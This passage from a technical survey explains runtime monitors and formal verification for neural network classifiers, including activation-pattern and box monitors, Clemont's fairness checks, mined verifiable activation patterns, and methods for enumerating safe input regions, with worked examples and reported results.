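To imitate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes to include the test images of the known classes, then tested the monitor on the same images. This necessarily eliminated the false warnings, because the monitor accepts everything used to build it. With the larger boxes, the monitor often still detected almost as many images from unknown classes as before, which is more informative.

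The box monitor took 2.1 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images on a laptop while watching four layers, or about 0.2 milliseconds per image. The pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons and ran out of memory on a layer of 84, where Cheng and colleagues had monitored only a quarter of the neurons. Octagons, a more precise shape that also limits the sums and differences of pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds. They detected fewer unknown images than boxes in four layers and raised more false warnings.

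Wu and colleagues tested box monitors on a digit classifier, using 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but the monitors on the last layer accepted a very large number of clothing pictures as digits. Smaller clusters reduced these misses for most digits but made no difference for four of the ten.

The monitor also stores boxes for training images that the network misclassified. If an input falls inside both a "correct" and an "incorrect" box for the predicted class, the monitor returns "uncertain" instead of accepting it. Frequent "uncertain" results mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the layer does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Engineers can test which explanation applies by making the boxes smaller.

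### What "provably robust" covers

Small changes in the input can set off both kinds of monitor. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes one deployed on a laboratory race track, where slight variations such as changes in daylight caused false alarms. Cheng's solution uses bound propagation, but applies it to the training data before deployment.

For each training image, the program computes limits on every monitored neuron that hold for all changes of up to Δ per pixel. Suppose the inputs to four ReLU neurons lie in

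[0.5, 0.9], [−0.1, 0.3], [−0.2, 0.4], [−0.8, −0.3].

Neuron 1 is always on and neuron 4 is always off, while neurons 2 and 3 can be either, so the monitor stores all four patterns that begin with 1 and end with 0. A BDD needs only two tests to represent this set, one for neuron 1 and one for neuron 4, so the undecided neurons do not multiply the number of cases as they do in branch and bound. A box monitor can use the same limits by extending its ranges to include them.

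If the monitor warns about an input, every training image is guaranteed to differ from that input by more than Δ in at least one pixel. "Provably" therefore means only that the monitor won't warn close to the training data. The network may still give a wrong answer there, or change its answer within Δ, without any warning. Loose bounds, which leave a verifier with "unknown", preserve this guarantee but make the monitor store more patterns and warn less often. A monitor that never warned would also satisfy the guarantee, and Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms raised hardly any warnings.

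On the track, a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. The new construction reduced false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent and detected darkness, a construction site or ice on the track about as often as before. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the rate applies to each picture, 0.125 per cent still means 135 false alarms an hour. A system would need a mild fallback, such as slowing down, or would have to wait for several warnings in a row before reacting.

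### Finding contradictions between past answers

Clemont, a tool that Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, uses neither training data nor activations. It stores every input and output of the network in use and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. For a sequence of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with outputs z₁, …, zₙ, it checks that

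for all i and j, if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then the distance between zᵢ and zⱼ is at most δ.

For a classifier, the second condition usually means that the classes are the same. This is global robustness restricted to the inputs that have occurred. Suppose the "high"/"low" classifier with its boundary at 0.5 receives 0.2, 0.45, 0.9 and then 0.52, and ε is 0.1. The last input is classified as "high", but 0.45 was classified as "low" and is only 0.07 away, so Clemont raises an alarm and reports 0.45 as the witness. If the last input had been 0.7, Clemont would not have raised an alarm, even though the classifier is the same.

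To find such pairs, Gupta and colleagues define a new distance between two decisions. It equals the distance between the inputs if the outputs are dissimilar, and infinity otherwise. The past decisions that contradict the current one are then exactly those within ε of it. Finding all stored points within a given distance is a standard problem, fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search. Most existing algorithms assume a fixed set of points, however, while Clemont's record grows with every input. The tool offers several ways to search it:

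- **Brute force** compares the new input with every stored one, so the time grows in proportion to both the number of stored inputs and their dimension.
- **Indexes** narrow the search. A k-d tree repeatedly divides the input space in two. Another method, SNN, assigns each input a single number such that inputs whose numbers differ by more than ε are also more than ε apart in straight-line distance. Rebuilding an index is slow, so Clemont does it only after a fixed number of new inputs and searches the most recent ones by brute force.
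- **A BDD of visited cells** works for the ℓ∞ distance. Clemont cuts each dimension into intervals of width ε and records which of the resulting cells contain past inputs. If the new input's cell and all adjacent cells are empty, there is no contradiction. Inputs in the same cell are always close enough to count. Inputs in adjacent cells may not be (0.41 and 0.59 are 0.18 apart), so Clemont compares them exactly.

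The ℓ∞ distance also allows parallel search, because two inputs are within ε only if they are within ε in every coordinate. Each processor thread searches some of the coordinates, and the matches are the inputs that every thread finds.

For image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues mixed ordinary images with altered copies, using the weakest and strongest networks from a public robustness benchmark. For fairness, they compared baseline networks with networks trained to treat similar people alike, in two designs each:

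| Data | Inputs | Dimensions | Brute-force time per input | Violations, weakest or baseline | Violations, strongest or fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 20,000 | 3,072 | 3.7 ms | 94.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked | 20,000 | 3,072 | 5.5 ms | 34.4% | 31.6% |
| ImageNet, attacked | 10,000 | 150,528 | 260 ms | 76.7% | 18.6% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 31 | 0.3 ms | 0.0% and 2.9% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
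| Adult (census) | 48,800 | 15 | 0.7 ms | 0.1% and 23.2% | 0.0% and 2.5% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,200 | 18 | 0.3 ms | 1.8% and 55.4% | 0.2% and 40.6% |

The paper lists image rates such as 0.948 and 0.196 in a column headed per cent, but they are probably fractions. Violation rates below 1 per cent would mean that the attacks almost always failed, even on the weakest networks.

These times depend on the length of the record but not on the size of the network, and the largest network had 366 million parameters. The ImageNet test needed 64 GB of memory for 10,000 images, which a camera would produce in under six minutes. Brute force was the fastest method in most of these tests because the records were short. The BDD was fastest on a physics data set with 10.5 million entries and made-up outputs when there were few dimensions and ε was large, but it was slowest on high-dimensional images.

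The high violation rates on images also depend on the altered copies, which guarantee that similar pairs exist. In ordinary use, there may be no inputs close enough to compare. The closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart, about ten times the ε of 8/255 used in the CIFAR tests. With that ε, Clemont would report no violations on the MNIST test set even if the network's answers were random.

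A looser definition of similarity produces more pairs. In another test, Gupta and colleagues used a separate network, DINOv2, to turn each image into 384 numbers that represent its content, and measured the distances between them. An alarm then depends on whether DINOv2 gives the two images similar numbers. When they added stronger fog, frost or similar effects, the number of violations usually fell. They suspect that the damaged images were too different from the originals to count as similar. Alarms can therefore become less frequent because the inputs are worse, even if the network is no better.

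Clemont seems best suited to decisions about people, where the data have few dimensions and similar cases are common. The verifier that Athavale and colleagues used took 171 minutes to prove a narrow fairness property of a small classifier that predicts reoffending. Clemont checks each new decision in well under a millisecond, but only against decisions it has already processed.

### What follows from an alarm or from silence

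| Monitor | An alarm establishes that | Silence establishes that |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | no correctly classified training input of the predicted class had a similar pattern | at least one did |
| Boxes | the neuron values lie outside every box for the predicted class | they lie inside a box, possibly far from any training input |
| Cheng's robust monitor | no training input lies within Δ | the neuron values are compatible with the stored limits |
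| Clemont | two similar inputs received dissimilar outputs | no such pair has occurred so far |

Only Clemont's alarm is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on both inputs. If both inputs belong to the same class, at least one answer is wrong, but Clemont cannot determine which. It may be the earlier one, which the system has already acted on. Some actions can be reversed later, such as a bank's loan decision, but others cannot, such as a car's turn. If the inputs lie on either side of a real class boundary, both answers may be right. An alarm about an unfamiliar pattern provides less information, but it arrives with the answer, in time for the system to use a fallback.

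The absence of an alarm does not prove that the network's current answer is correct or even stable. In this respect all four monitors are weaker than a per-input certificate, which at least proves that nearby inputs get the same class.

### Monitoring when conditions change

The MNIST error rates come from images much like the training data, but a deployed system may encounter a new camera or a different season. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the frequency of warnings as a sign of such a shift. A single warning means little, but if a monitor normally warns about 2 per cent of images, the chance of ten warnings among the next 100 would be less than one in 10,000 without a shift, assuming the images are independent.

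More images make a shift easier to detect, but they also take longer to collect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) measured this trade-off with statistical tests on groups of images. When the images came from a different collection than the training images, detection rates generally rose with group size. The reported running times exclude the time needed to collect enough images, which depends on the application.

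A shift does not always make the network less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor designed to warn only when a shift reduces accuracy. Engineers set its false-alarm rate for when there is no shift. Under certain assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, D3M provably detects harmful shifts and tends to ignore harmless ones. Such a warning is closer to what a user wants than a warning about unfamiliar inputs, but users cannot check the assumptions in deployment because they have no labels.

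Other monitors learn to predict errors directly. A network can misclassify a scene in fog or at night with high confidence, so *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) trains a second network to recognise failures from how activations change from layer to layer. Its warnings are predictions, so they don't provide the certainty about the training data that a stored set of patterns does.

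Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that such monitors measure a substitute for correctness, and that researchers do not yet fully understand when the monitors work. They recommend testing each monitor before deployment, for instance on artificially altered images, and keeping logs during use to find the failures it missed. The logs matter because a monitor is most useful for changes that engineers did not think of, and so could not include in the tests.

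## How can regions be mined from a network's activation patterns?

If a verifier proves before deployment that all inputs with a stored activation pattern get the same class, a pattern monitor that finds a match at run time has a proof that the current input gets that class. The lookup takes one run of the network and some comparisons, so the 33-millisecond deadline is no longer a problem. Engineers instead have to find patterns that many future inputs will follow and that a verifier can still check.

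### Why ε-balls miss new inputs

The usual specifications cover ε-balls around known inputs, so a new input has a proof only if it falls inside one of them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set to show how rarely this happens. The most similar training image differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel, according to a follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Yet the network classifies an altered image only 0.2 away from that training image as an 8.

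Any ball around the training image that is large enough to contain the test image therefore also contains the false 8. The claim that the network classifies every image in the ball as a 1 is false, so no verifier, however fast, can prove it.

This example is typical. In every digit class, even the two most similar images are much more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues report that balls around the training images cover none of the test images. They compare such specifications to an overfitted model, which fits its training data but generalizes poorly.

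Engineers want to cover the data manifold, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines as the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in operation. They can describe part of it indirectly using a trained network's activation patterns, because inputs of the same class often activate similar sets of neurons, even when their pixel values are far apart.

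### A small network with four neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B), D = ReLU(0.1B − 0.5A)

The scores are y₁ = C − D for class 1 and y₂ = D − C for class 2. These are the neuron states for five inputs:

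| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | on | off | 1 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | on | off | 1 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | off | on | 2 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | off | on | 2 |

Every input with the same complete activation pattern as (1, −1) belongs to class 1. With B and D off, C equals 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive because A is on, so y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. Starting from one input, we have proved the class of a whole region. But on a large network, a complete pattern may fit only the original input and a few nearly identical ones.

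Gopinath and colleagues therefore remove constraints greedily and check each step with a verifier:

1. They free all the neurons in the last hidden layer, here C and D. The proof still succeeds, because "A on, B off" already forces C on and D off.
2. They free the layer before it. No constraints remain, and (0, 1) is a counterexample, so they restore that layer.
3. They try to free the restored neurons one at a time. Without the constraint on B, the region includes (4, 3), which belongs to class 2. Without the constraint on A, it includes (−1, 0), where all four neurons are off and the scores are tied. Both constraints stay.

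The resulting pattern, "A on, B off", describes the inputs with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a wedge that fills a quarter of the plane. The method needs at most n + m verifier calls for a network of n layers with up to m neurons each, or about 56 for an ACAS Xu network.

Like complete patterns, patterns of this kind always describe convex regions, because they include every neuron that feeds into a constrained one. But they still fix all the early layers, which keeps the regions small.

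A layer pattern constrains neurons in only one later layer. "C on, D off" also includes (1, 0), even though B is on there, so it joins several convex pieces into one region. To find such patterns, Gopinath and colleagues run many inputs through the network and train a decision tree to predict the class from the states of one layer. In the table, the state of C alone separates the classes perfectly. A tree for the first layer can use "A on, B off", but has to discard "A on, B on" because it occurs once in each class. The verifier then checks the remaining patterns, starting with the one that the most inputs follow.

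### Proofs for an aircraft controller

Gopinath and colleagues applied this to one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 inputs. Learning the trees took four and a half minutes and produced 25 patterns. One pattern, in the fifth layer, predicted "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 inputs, or 28 per cent of the data.

The verifier proved this pattern only after the method strengthened it. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the method first adds to the pattern every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all matching inputs. If the proof still fails, the method fixes the whole layer to the states of a single input. This pattern took two such steps, and the proof then finished within five minutes. It covers the whole strengthened pattern and is not restricted to an ε-ball. However, the 109,417 inputs matched the pattern before strengthening.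 The first step keeps all of them, but the second may lose many.

Gopinath and colleagues also extracted 3,600 smaller patterns from the same data, which fix the neurons through the fifth layer. They proved all of them, again for the whole pattern, in an average of a minute each. The total was 60 hours of computation, compared with five minutes for the single layer pattern.

A proved pattern can also shorten other proofs. One ACAS Xu property requires "clear of conflict" throughout a given box of distances, angles and speeds, and the verifier took 31 minutes to prove it directly. Gopinath and colleagues instead proved that every input in the box follows the layer-five pattern, and that every input with that pattern gets "clear of conflict". The two proofs took seven minutes together, and engineers can reuse the second proof for other boxes.

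In this test, the proof succeeded only once the pattern constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For two other properties, including one whose proof attempt had timed out after 12 hours, no single pattern covered all the known inputs in the region.

### Counting how often each neuron is on

Geng and colleagues mine one pattern per class, across all layers at once. For each neuron, they calculate the share of the class's training images for which it is on. The pattern requires the neuron to be on if that share is at least δ, and off if it is at most 1 − δ. All other neurons are free.

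In the toy table, class 1 has three inputs. A and C are on for all three, B is on for one, and D is on for none. With δ = 1, the pattern requires A and C to be on and D to be off. With δ = 0.6, it also requires B to be off, because B is off for two of the three inputs, so the input (1, 0) no longer fits. A lower threshold therefore gives a stricter pattern and a smaller region, although Geng and colleagues call the pattern "relaxed".

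The verifier then has to prove that every input with the pattern gets the class the pattern was mined for. For the toy pattern this is immediate, since y₁ = C > 0 and y₂ = −C. On a real network, the constraints shorten the search because branch and bound no longer has to split on the fixed neurons. The MNIST network in the main experiment has four layers of 256 neurons. According to the follow-up paper, the pattern for digit 1 with δ = 0.99 fixes 745 of the 1,024 neurons, which leaves at most 279 undecided.

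Geng and colleagues counted how many test images follow the patterns:

| Threshold δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | Images of any digit that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases where an image follows another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 of 1,135 (84%) | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 of 1,135 (40%) | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 of 1,135 (11%) | 7.8% | 0 |

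Coverage falls so steeply because δ applies to each neuron separately. With δ = 0.99, each of the 745 constraints can fail on up to 1 per cent of the training images, and a single failure excludes an image. The share of images that follow the whole pattern can therefore be below 99 per cent.

In the paper's main result, Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to prove that no input with the pattern for digit 1 at δ = 0.99 is assigned to any of the nine other classes. The proof holds for the whole pattern, without an ε-ball, and the pattern covers 84 per cent of the test images of a 1. The abstract gives this figure as coverage of MNIST, but the average over all digits is 78 per cent, and the paper reports a whole-pattern proof only for digit 1.

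They also proved a weaker result for all ten digits at δ = 0.99, that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. This is often trivial. For example, the toy pattern for class 2 is "B on, C off, D on", so no input can follow both it and a pattern that has C on.

At δ = 1, by contrast, for any pair of digits they could construct an input that follows both patterns. The network assigns that input only one class, so it is a counterexample to at least one of the two patterns. At most one of the ten patterns could therefore be proved at δ = 1. This setting covers 97.5 per cent of the test images, but it is almost useless as a specification.

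### Restricting the pattern to a ball

When the proof for a whole pattern fails or takes too long, a verifier can check only the inputs that follow the pattern and lie within ε of a reference image. Geng and colleagues tested this on seven MNIST images from the 2021 competition that have an adversarial example inside their ball. One of the seven was tested on a larger network, with six layers of 256 neurons. With δ = 0.99, the verifier completed the proof for all seven images at radius 0.05 and for six at 0.3.

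These proofs cover only the intersection of the pattern and the ball. The network still misclassifies the adversarial examples in the balls, but these don't follow the pattern, so the proofs don't cover them. At run time, such a proof would apply only to an input that follows the pattern and is within 0.3 of the reference image. New images would rarely qualify, since no two MNIST test images are that close.

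The CIFAR-10 experiment used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons, the largest network on which any of these pattern proofs succeeded. With δ = 1 there was no pattern, because no neuron had the same state for every training image of a class. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual radius, the verifier succeeded on three of seven images with δ = 0.9, two with δ = 0.95 and none with δ = 0.99.

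Each of these proofs again concerns an intersection and rules out only one of the nine wrong classes. Geng and colleagues point out that a ball with ten times the radius has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume, but the part of the ball that follows the pattern may be far smaller. On MNIST, fewer than 8 per cent of test images followed their pattern at δ = 0.9.

### Dropping the neurons a proof does not need

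Frequency counting keeps every neuron that behaves consistently, even if the proof doesn't depend on it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues look for minimal patterns, where removing any constraint would break the proof.

The toy pattern "A on, C on, D off" is not minimal:

1. Drop A. The proof used only C and D, so it still succeeds.
2. Drop C. Now (2, 1) is in the region. All its second-layer neurons are off, the scores are tied at 0, and the proof fails. The constraint on C stays.
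3. Drop D. If C is on, then 0.5A is greater than 0.2B, so 0.1B − 0.5A is negative and D is off anyway. The proof succeeds.

The remaining pattern, "C on", covers about 44 per cent of the plane, compared with 25 per cent for the wedge "A on, B off". Both patterns are minimal, so the order in which the program tries the neurons can affect how much of the plane the final pattern covers.

Each dropped constraint enlarges the region, which makes the proof harder. The larger region may contain a counterexample, as in step 2, and even if it does not, the verifier may have to split on the freed neuron. A proof for a large region also holds on every smaller region inside it, so one pass through the neurons is enough. If the program cannot drop a neuron's constraint early on, it cannot drop it later, when the region is larger.

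This exact method, called Coarsen, needs one verifier call per neuron in the pattern. The MNIST patterns require over 700 calls, each limited to five minutes, so one digit can take up to about 62 hours. If a call times out, the program keeps the neuron, so the final pattern may contain constraints that a faster verifier could have removed.

A randomised version drops several neurons from the pattern at once. Each neuron stays with probability θ = e^(−1/s), where s is the target size of the pattern. If s particular neurons are necessary, all of them stay with probability θˢ = 1/e, or about 37 per cent. If the proof succeeds, the program continues from the smaller pattern. Otherwise it draws again. Because s is unknown in advance, the program adjusts θ until about 37 per cent of the attempts succeed.

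The third method uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter. Attacks such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, produce these examples. The program keeps each neuron whose state differs from the mined pattern in at least one adversarial example. Suppose (4, 3) is the adversarial example for "A on, C on, D off". It has A on, C off and D on, so the program keeps C and D. One verifier call confirms "C on, D off". This pattern took one call instead of four (including the initial check of the mined pattern), but it is not minimal.

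Geng and colleagues compared the methods on a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and on the MNIST network with four layers of 256:

| Network and class | Method | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test inputs covered | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Counting only | 102 | 1 | 81.4% | 1 |
| | Exact | 31 | 102 | 95.4% | 10⁵ |
| | Random | 42 | 47 | 92.3% | 10³ |
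| | Adversarial examples | 61 | 1 | 89.4% | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 1 | Counting only | 745 | 1 | 70.1% | 1 |
| | Exact | 491 | 745 | 98.6% | 10⁶ |
| | Random | 559 | 27 | 93.7% | 10³ |
| | Adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 85.5% | 10² |

Removing a third of the constraints greatly increased coverage on MNIST. The exact pattern now covers almost as many images of a 1 as the pattern with δ = 1 did, and this time the verifier accepted it.

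These figures need some caution. For the same digit and threshold, the coverage for counting alone is 70 per cent here and 84 per cent in the 2022 paper. The results for six of the seven digits outside the main comparison exactly repeat the neuron counts of digits 0, 1 and 4, which looks like a copying error. The theory also does not explain why the random method is so fast. Its bound on the number of calls is roughly e·s·ln n, or nearly 9,000 for the MNIST pattern, compared with 745 for the exact method and the 27 that the program reportedly needed.

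The region each proof covers is also unclear. The version that Geng, Wang and colleagues published in 2025 counts a pattern as a specification only if the proof covers the whole pattern. The longer version also accepts a proof for the pattern's intersection with an ε-ball, and it reports the same numbers without stating which rule applied. If some proofs cover only the intersection, the coverage column overstates how many test inputs have a proof.

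### What the volume estimates mean

Calculating the exact volume of a pattern's region is at least NP-hard, so Geng and colleagues estimate it. They choose a training image near the middle of the region and change one pixel at a time, up and down, until the network's activations no longer match the pattern. The range found for each pixel is one side length of a box, and the volume of that box is the estimate. The corners of the box may lie outside the region, and parts of the region may lie outside the box, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

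A factor of a million also means less in 784 dimensions than it would in three. If every side of a box grows by 1.8 per cent, its volume grows by

1.018⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁶.

The coverage of test images is a better guide to how useful a pattern is.

For ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues varied only the two inputs that give the other aircraft's position, so they could measure the covered area directly. Balls around three reference points covered 4 per cent of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern mined from the whole region covered 26 per cent, and dropping neurons from the pattern raised this to 32 per cent. In the 2025 version, dropping neurons raised coverage from 21 to 54 per cent. In both versions, a large part of the region has no proof, even though only two inputs vary.

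### What a proved pattern leaves open

As with a robustness certificate, the proved class may be wrong for some or all of the inputs in the region. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for digit 1. They argue that the label is wrong, since the image looks like a 1 to people too. (They count no such image for this digit at δ = 0.99, so the example may come from a different setting.) In other cases the network may be wrong, and the proof would then guarantee the same mistake for every input that follows the pattern.

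The table of thresholds indicates how often this could happen. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 test images follow some digit's pattern, and 24 of them (0.3 per cent) have a different label. The robustness-radius check by Liu and colleagues left a similar estimated error rate on a different MNIST network. It rejected only 4 per cent of the images, compared with the 22 per cent that follow no pattern at this threshold, but it needed a verifier call for every image, while the pattern lookup needs none.

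The region may also contain inputs that belong to no class. The toy network has no biases, so multiplying an input by 1,000 does not change its pattern, and the wedge extends to infinity. The pattern that Geng and colleagues describe as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 is more accurately a description of some inputs that the network classifies as 1. It leaves out 16 per cent of the real 1s in the test set, and the method does not prevent it from including images that no person would recognise as a digit.

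Mined patterns also depend on the data they were mined from. If a new camera produces darker pictures, fewer of those pictures may match the patterns mined from the old training set. The proofs would stay valid, because they hold for every input that matches a pattern, but coverage would fall and the system would have to use its fallback more often.

The final step is to complete the proof. On/off constraints keep the problem piecewise linear. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers can solve such problems exactly but often approximate them to save time. A pattern makes the proof easier only by fixing neurons, and each fixed neuron can reduce the pattern's coverage. The exact pattern for digit 1 leaves 533 of 1,024 neurons free, nearly twice as many as counting alone leaves free.

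For VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, Geng and colleagues used adversarial examples to estimate patterns for five classes, considering only the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers. Each pattern fixes 661 to 1,863 neurons and covers 23 to 41 per cent of the test images in its class. A variant called gradient search produced patterns that fix only 256 to 611 neurons and cover 44 to 87 per cent. The researchers did not attempt to prove any of these patterns, so for now the patterns can serve only as run-time monitors.

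In a test with 100 adversarial examples per image, the patterns estimated from adversarial examples rejected every one. However, the method keeps exactly the neurons that behave differently under attack, and the test used the same two kinds of attack as the method. The test did not include attacks designed to preserve the pattern while changing the class, which a proof would rule out.

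## How can safe regions be found directly in the input space?

An activation pattern describes a region through the network's neurons, so it is hard to tell which inputs the region contains. A box in the input space is easier to understand. For an aircraft controller, it might contain every situation in which another aircraft is between 5 and 8 kilometres away and flying slower. A system can also check whether an input lies in a box without running the network. Methods for finding such regions differ in where they search and whether they prove a region safe or only test it.

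### Listing every safe input

A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample. Suppose the "high"/"low" classifier from the running example must output "high" on [0, 2]. The input 0.2 is a counterexample, so the verifier reports "violated", although the classifier outputs "high" on three-quarters of the region, from 0.5 to 2.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, call the problem of finding this whole set AllDNN-Verification. For a network f, an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the answer is

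Γ = {x in X : f(x) lies in Y}

In the example, Γ is [0.5, 2]. Other researchers call Γ the preimage of Y. *PREMAP* (2024) approximates it when X is a box and linear inequalities define Y.

Knowing Γ helps engineers compare networks. The ACAS Xu networks advise the action with the lowest score, and one property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. More than 30 of the 45 networks violate this property, and an ordinary verifier returns the same answer for all of them. In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari measured the violations exactly for three of these networks. The violations made up 0.15, 1.43 and 2.2 per cent of the region. The calculation took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network on a graphics card, even though the networks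 have only five inputs.

AllDNN-Verification is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The network built earlier from such a formula shows why, after one change. Before each variable x enters the network, replace it with

h(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2)

h(x) is 0 for x up to 1/3, 1 for x from 2/3 upwards, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. As before, the network accepts an input only if every h(x) is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Each solution of the formula now corresponds to a cube of accepted inputs with sides of 1/3. With n variables, the volume of Γ is therefore the number of solutions divided by 3ⁿ, so computing Γ and its volume gives the number of solutions. The cubes do not touch, so if the formula has a billion solutions, describing Γ as a list of boxes takes a billion boxes.

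Approximating the volume is also hard. An estimate that is always within a factor of two of the true volume must be 0 when the formula has no solution and positive when it has one, so computing it would solve 3-SAT. Practical methods therefore look for only part of Γ or accept a small risk of error.

### Starting from labelled inputs

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) uses labelled inputs to choose which regions to verify. It groups nearby inputs into clusters and keeps dividing the clusters until each contains only one class. It then draws a ball around the centre of each cluster, and a verifier tries to prove that the network assigns the cluster's class to every point in the ball. If the known "high" inputs of the classifier in the running example are 0.7, 1.3 and 1.9, a ball of radius 0.6 around 1.3 contains all three, and the proof succeeds.

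The verifier checks each wrong class separately. If it finds a counterexample for one class, it may still prove that the network assigns no input in the ball to the others, which may be enough if only some mistakes are dangerous. Gopinath and colleagues found balls that were safe against every wrong class and balls that were safe against only some, for both MNIST and ACAS Xu.

These proofs are as certain as any others from a sound verifier, but the search can only find candidate regions where there are data. It also works poorly for images, because a ball large enough to hold several images will often contain misclassified ones too, as the example of the handwritten 1 in the previous section showed.

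### Growing a ball until it meets a violation

A ball drawn around a cluster may stop well short of the nearest violation, or extend past it. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, compute the distance to that violation instead. From a safe input c, an optimiser solves

minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to f(x) ≤ 0

where f is now a margin that is positive when the output is acceptable. Every input closer to c than the solution is safe, so this distance is the largest possible radius for a ball around c.

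The radius depends heavily on c. In the running example, count inputs outside [0, 2] as violations too. From c = 0.8, the nearest violation is at 0.5, so the radius is only 0.3. The first version of the method, LEVIS-α, moves the centre to make room for a larger ball:

1. It finds the nearest violation on one side of c, here 0.5, and the nearest one on the opposite side, here 2. With d inputs, it looks for d such pairs along perpendicular directions.
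2. It moves c to the average of all these points, here 1.25.
3. It repeats both steps until the radius stops changing.

In the example, the radius grows to 0.75 and the ball fills the whole safe interval. Chehade and colleagues prove that, for a bounded safe set, the process converges to a ball that touches the boundary in at least two places, though it may not be the largest ball that fits. The averaging seems to rely on the safe set having a fairly regular shape, because the average of several boundary points of a crescent-shaped set can fall outside it.

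The second version, LEVIS-β, collects many balls. From c = 0.8, it might search to the right, where the first violation is at 2. It then places a new centre at about 1.55, halfway between the violation and 1.097, a point just inside the edge of the current ball. The new centre must be safe because no violation lies between 0.8 and 2. Its ball reaches from 1.097 to 2, so the two balls cover the safe interval.

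On a network with three inputs and fewer than 100 neurons that predicts flows in a small power grid, the exact radius around a fixed centre was 16.2. A bound based on the Lipschitz constant gave only 4.5. Moving the centre with LEVIS-α produced radii three to nine times as large as methods that keep it fixed.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 894 neurons, Chehade and colleagues used a faster solver. It rewrites each ReLU without a yes/no variable, as E-Globe does, and restores these variables only for neurons whose state remains ambiguous. The time per ball fell from 10.5 to 1.3 seconds on MNIST and from 17.5 to 6 seconds on CIFAR-10. But the solver is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only if all the other neurons keep the states it found for them. If it misses a closer violation, the radius is too large and the "safe" ball contains an unsafe input. The reported deviation from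 the true optimum was at most 0.004. A sound verifier could check each ball afterwards, but this would use up some of the time saved.

Most of the MNIST balls had a radius below 0.07. In 784 dimensions, such a ball fills less than 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ of the input domain. The paper's main text describes the balls' sizes and locations but does not estimate how much of the safe set they cover.

### Working backwards from the output

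Balls and boxes fit poorly against a slanted boundary, so preimage methods use bound propagation to find regions that fit better. CROWN bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input. The network satisfies the specification wherever the lower function is high enough to satisfy it, and violates the specification wherever the upper function is too low.

On [0, 2], CROWN gives the running example the bounds

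x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x

The lower function reaches 0.5 at x = 1, so every input in [1, 2] is certainly "high". The upper function stays below 0.5 until x = 0.5, so every input below 0.5 is certainly "low". Only the inputs between 0.5 and 1 remain undecided. If the program splits the region at 1, the bounds on the left half become exact, because f(x) = x there, and the set proved "high" grows to [0.5, 2]. With more inputs, each linear function cuts a box along a flat surface, and the safe piece is a polytope.

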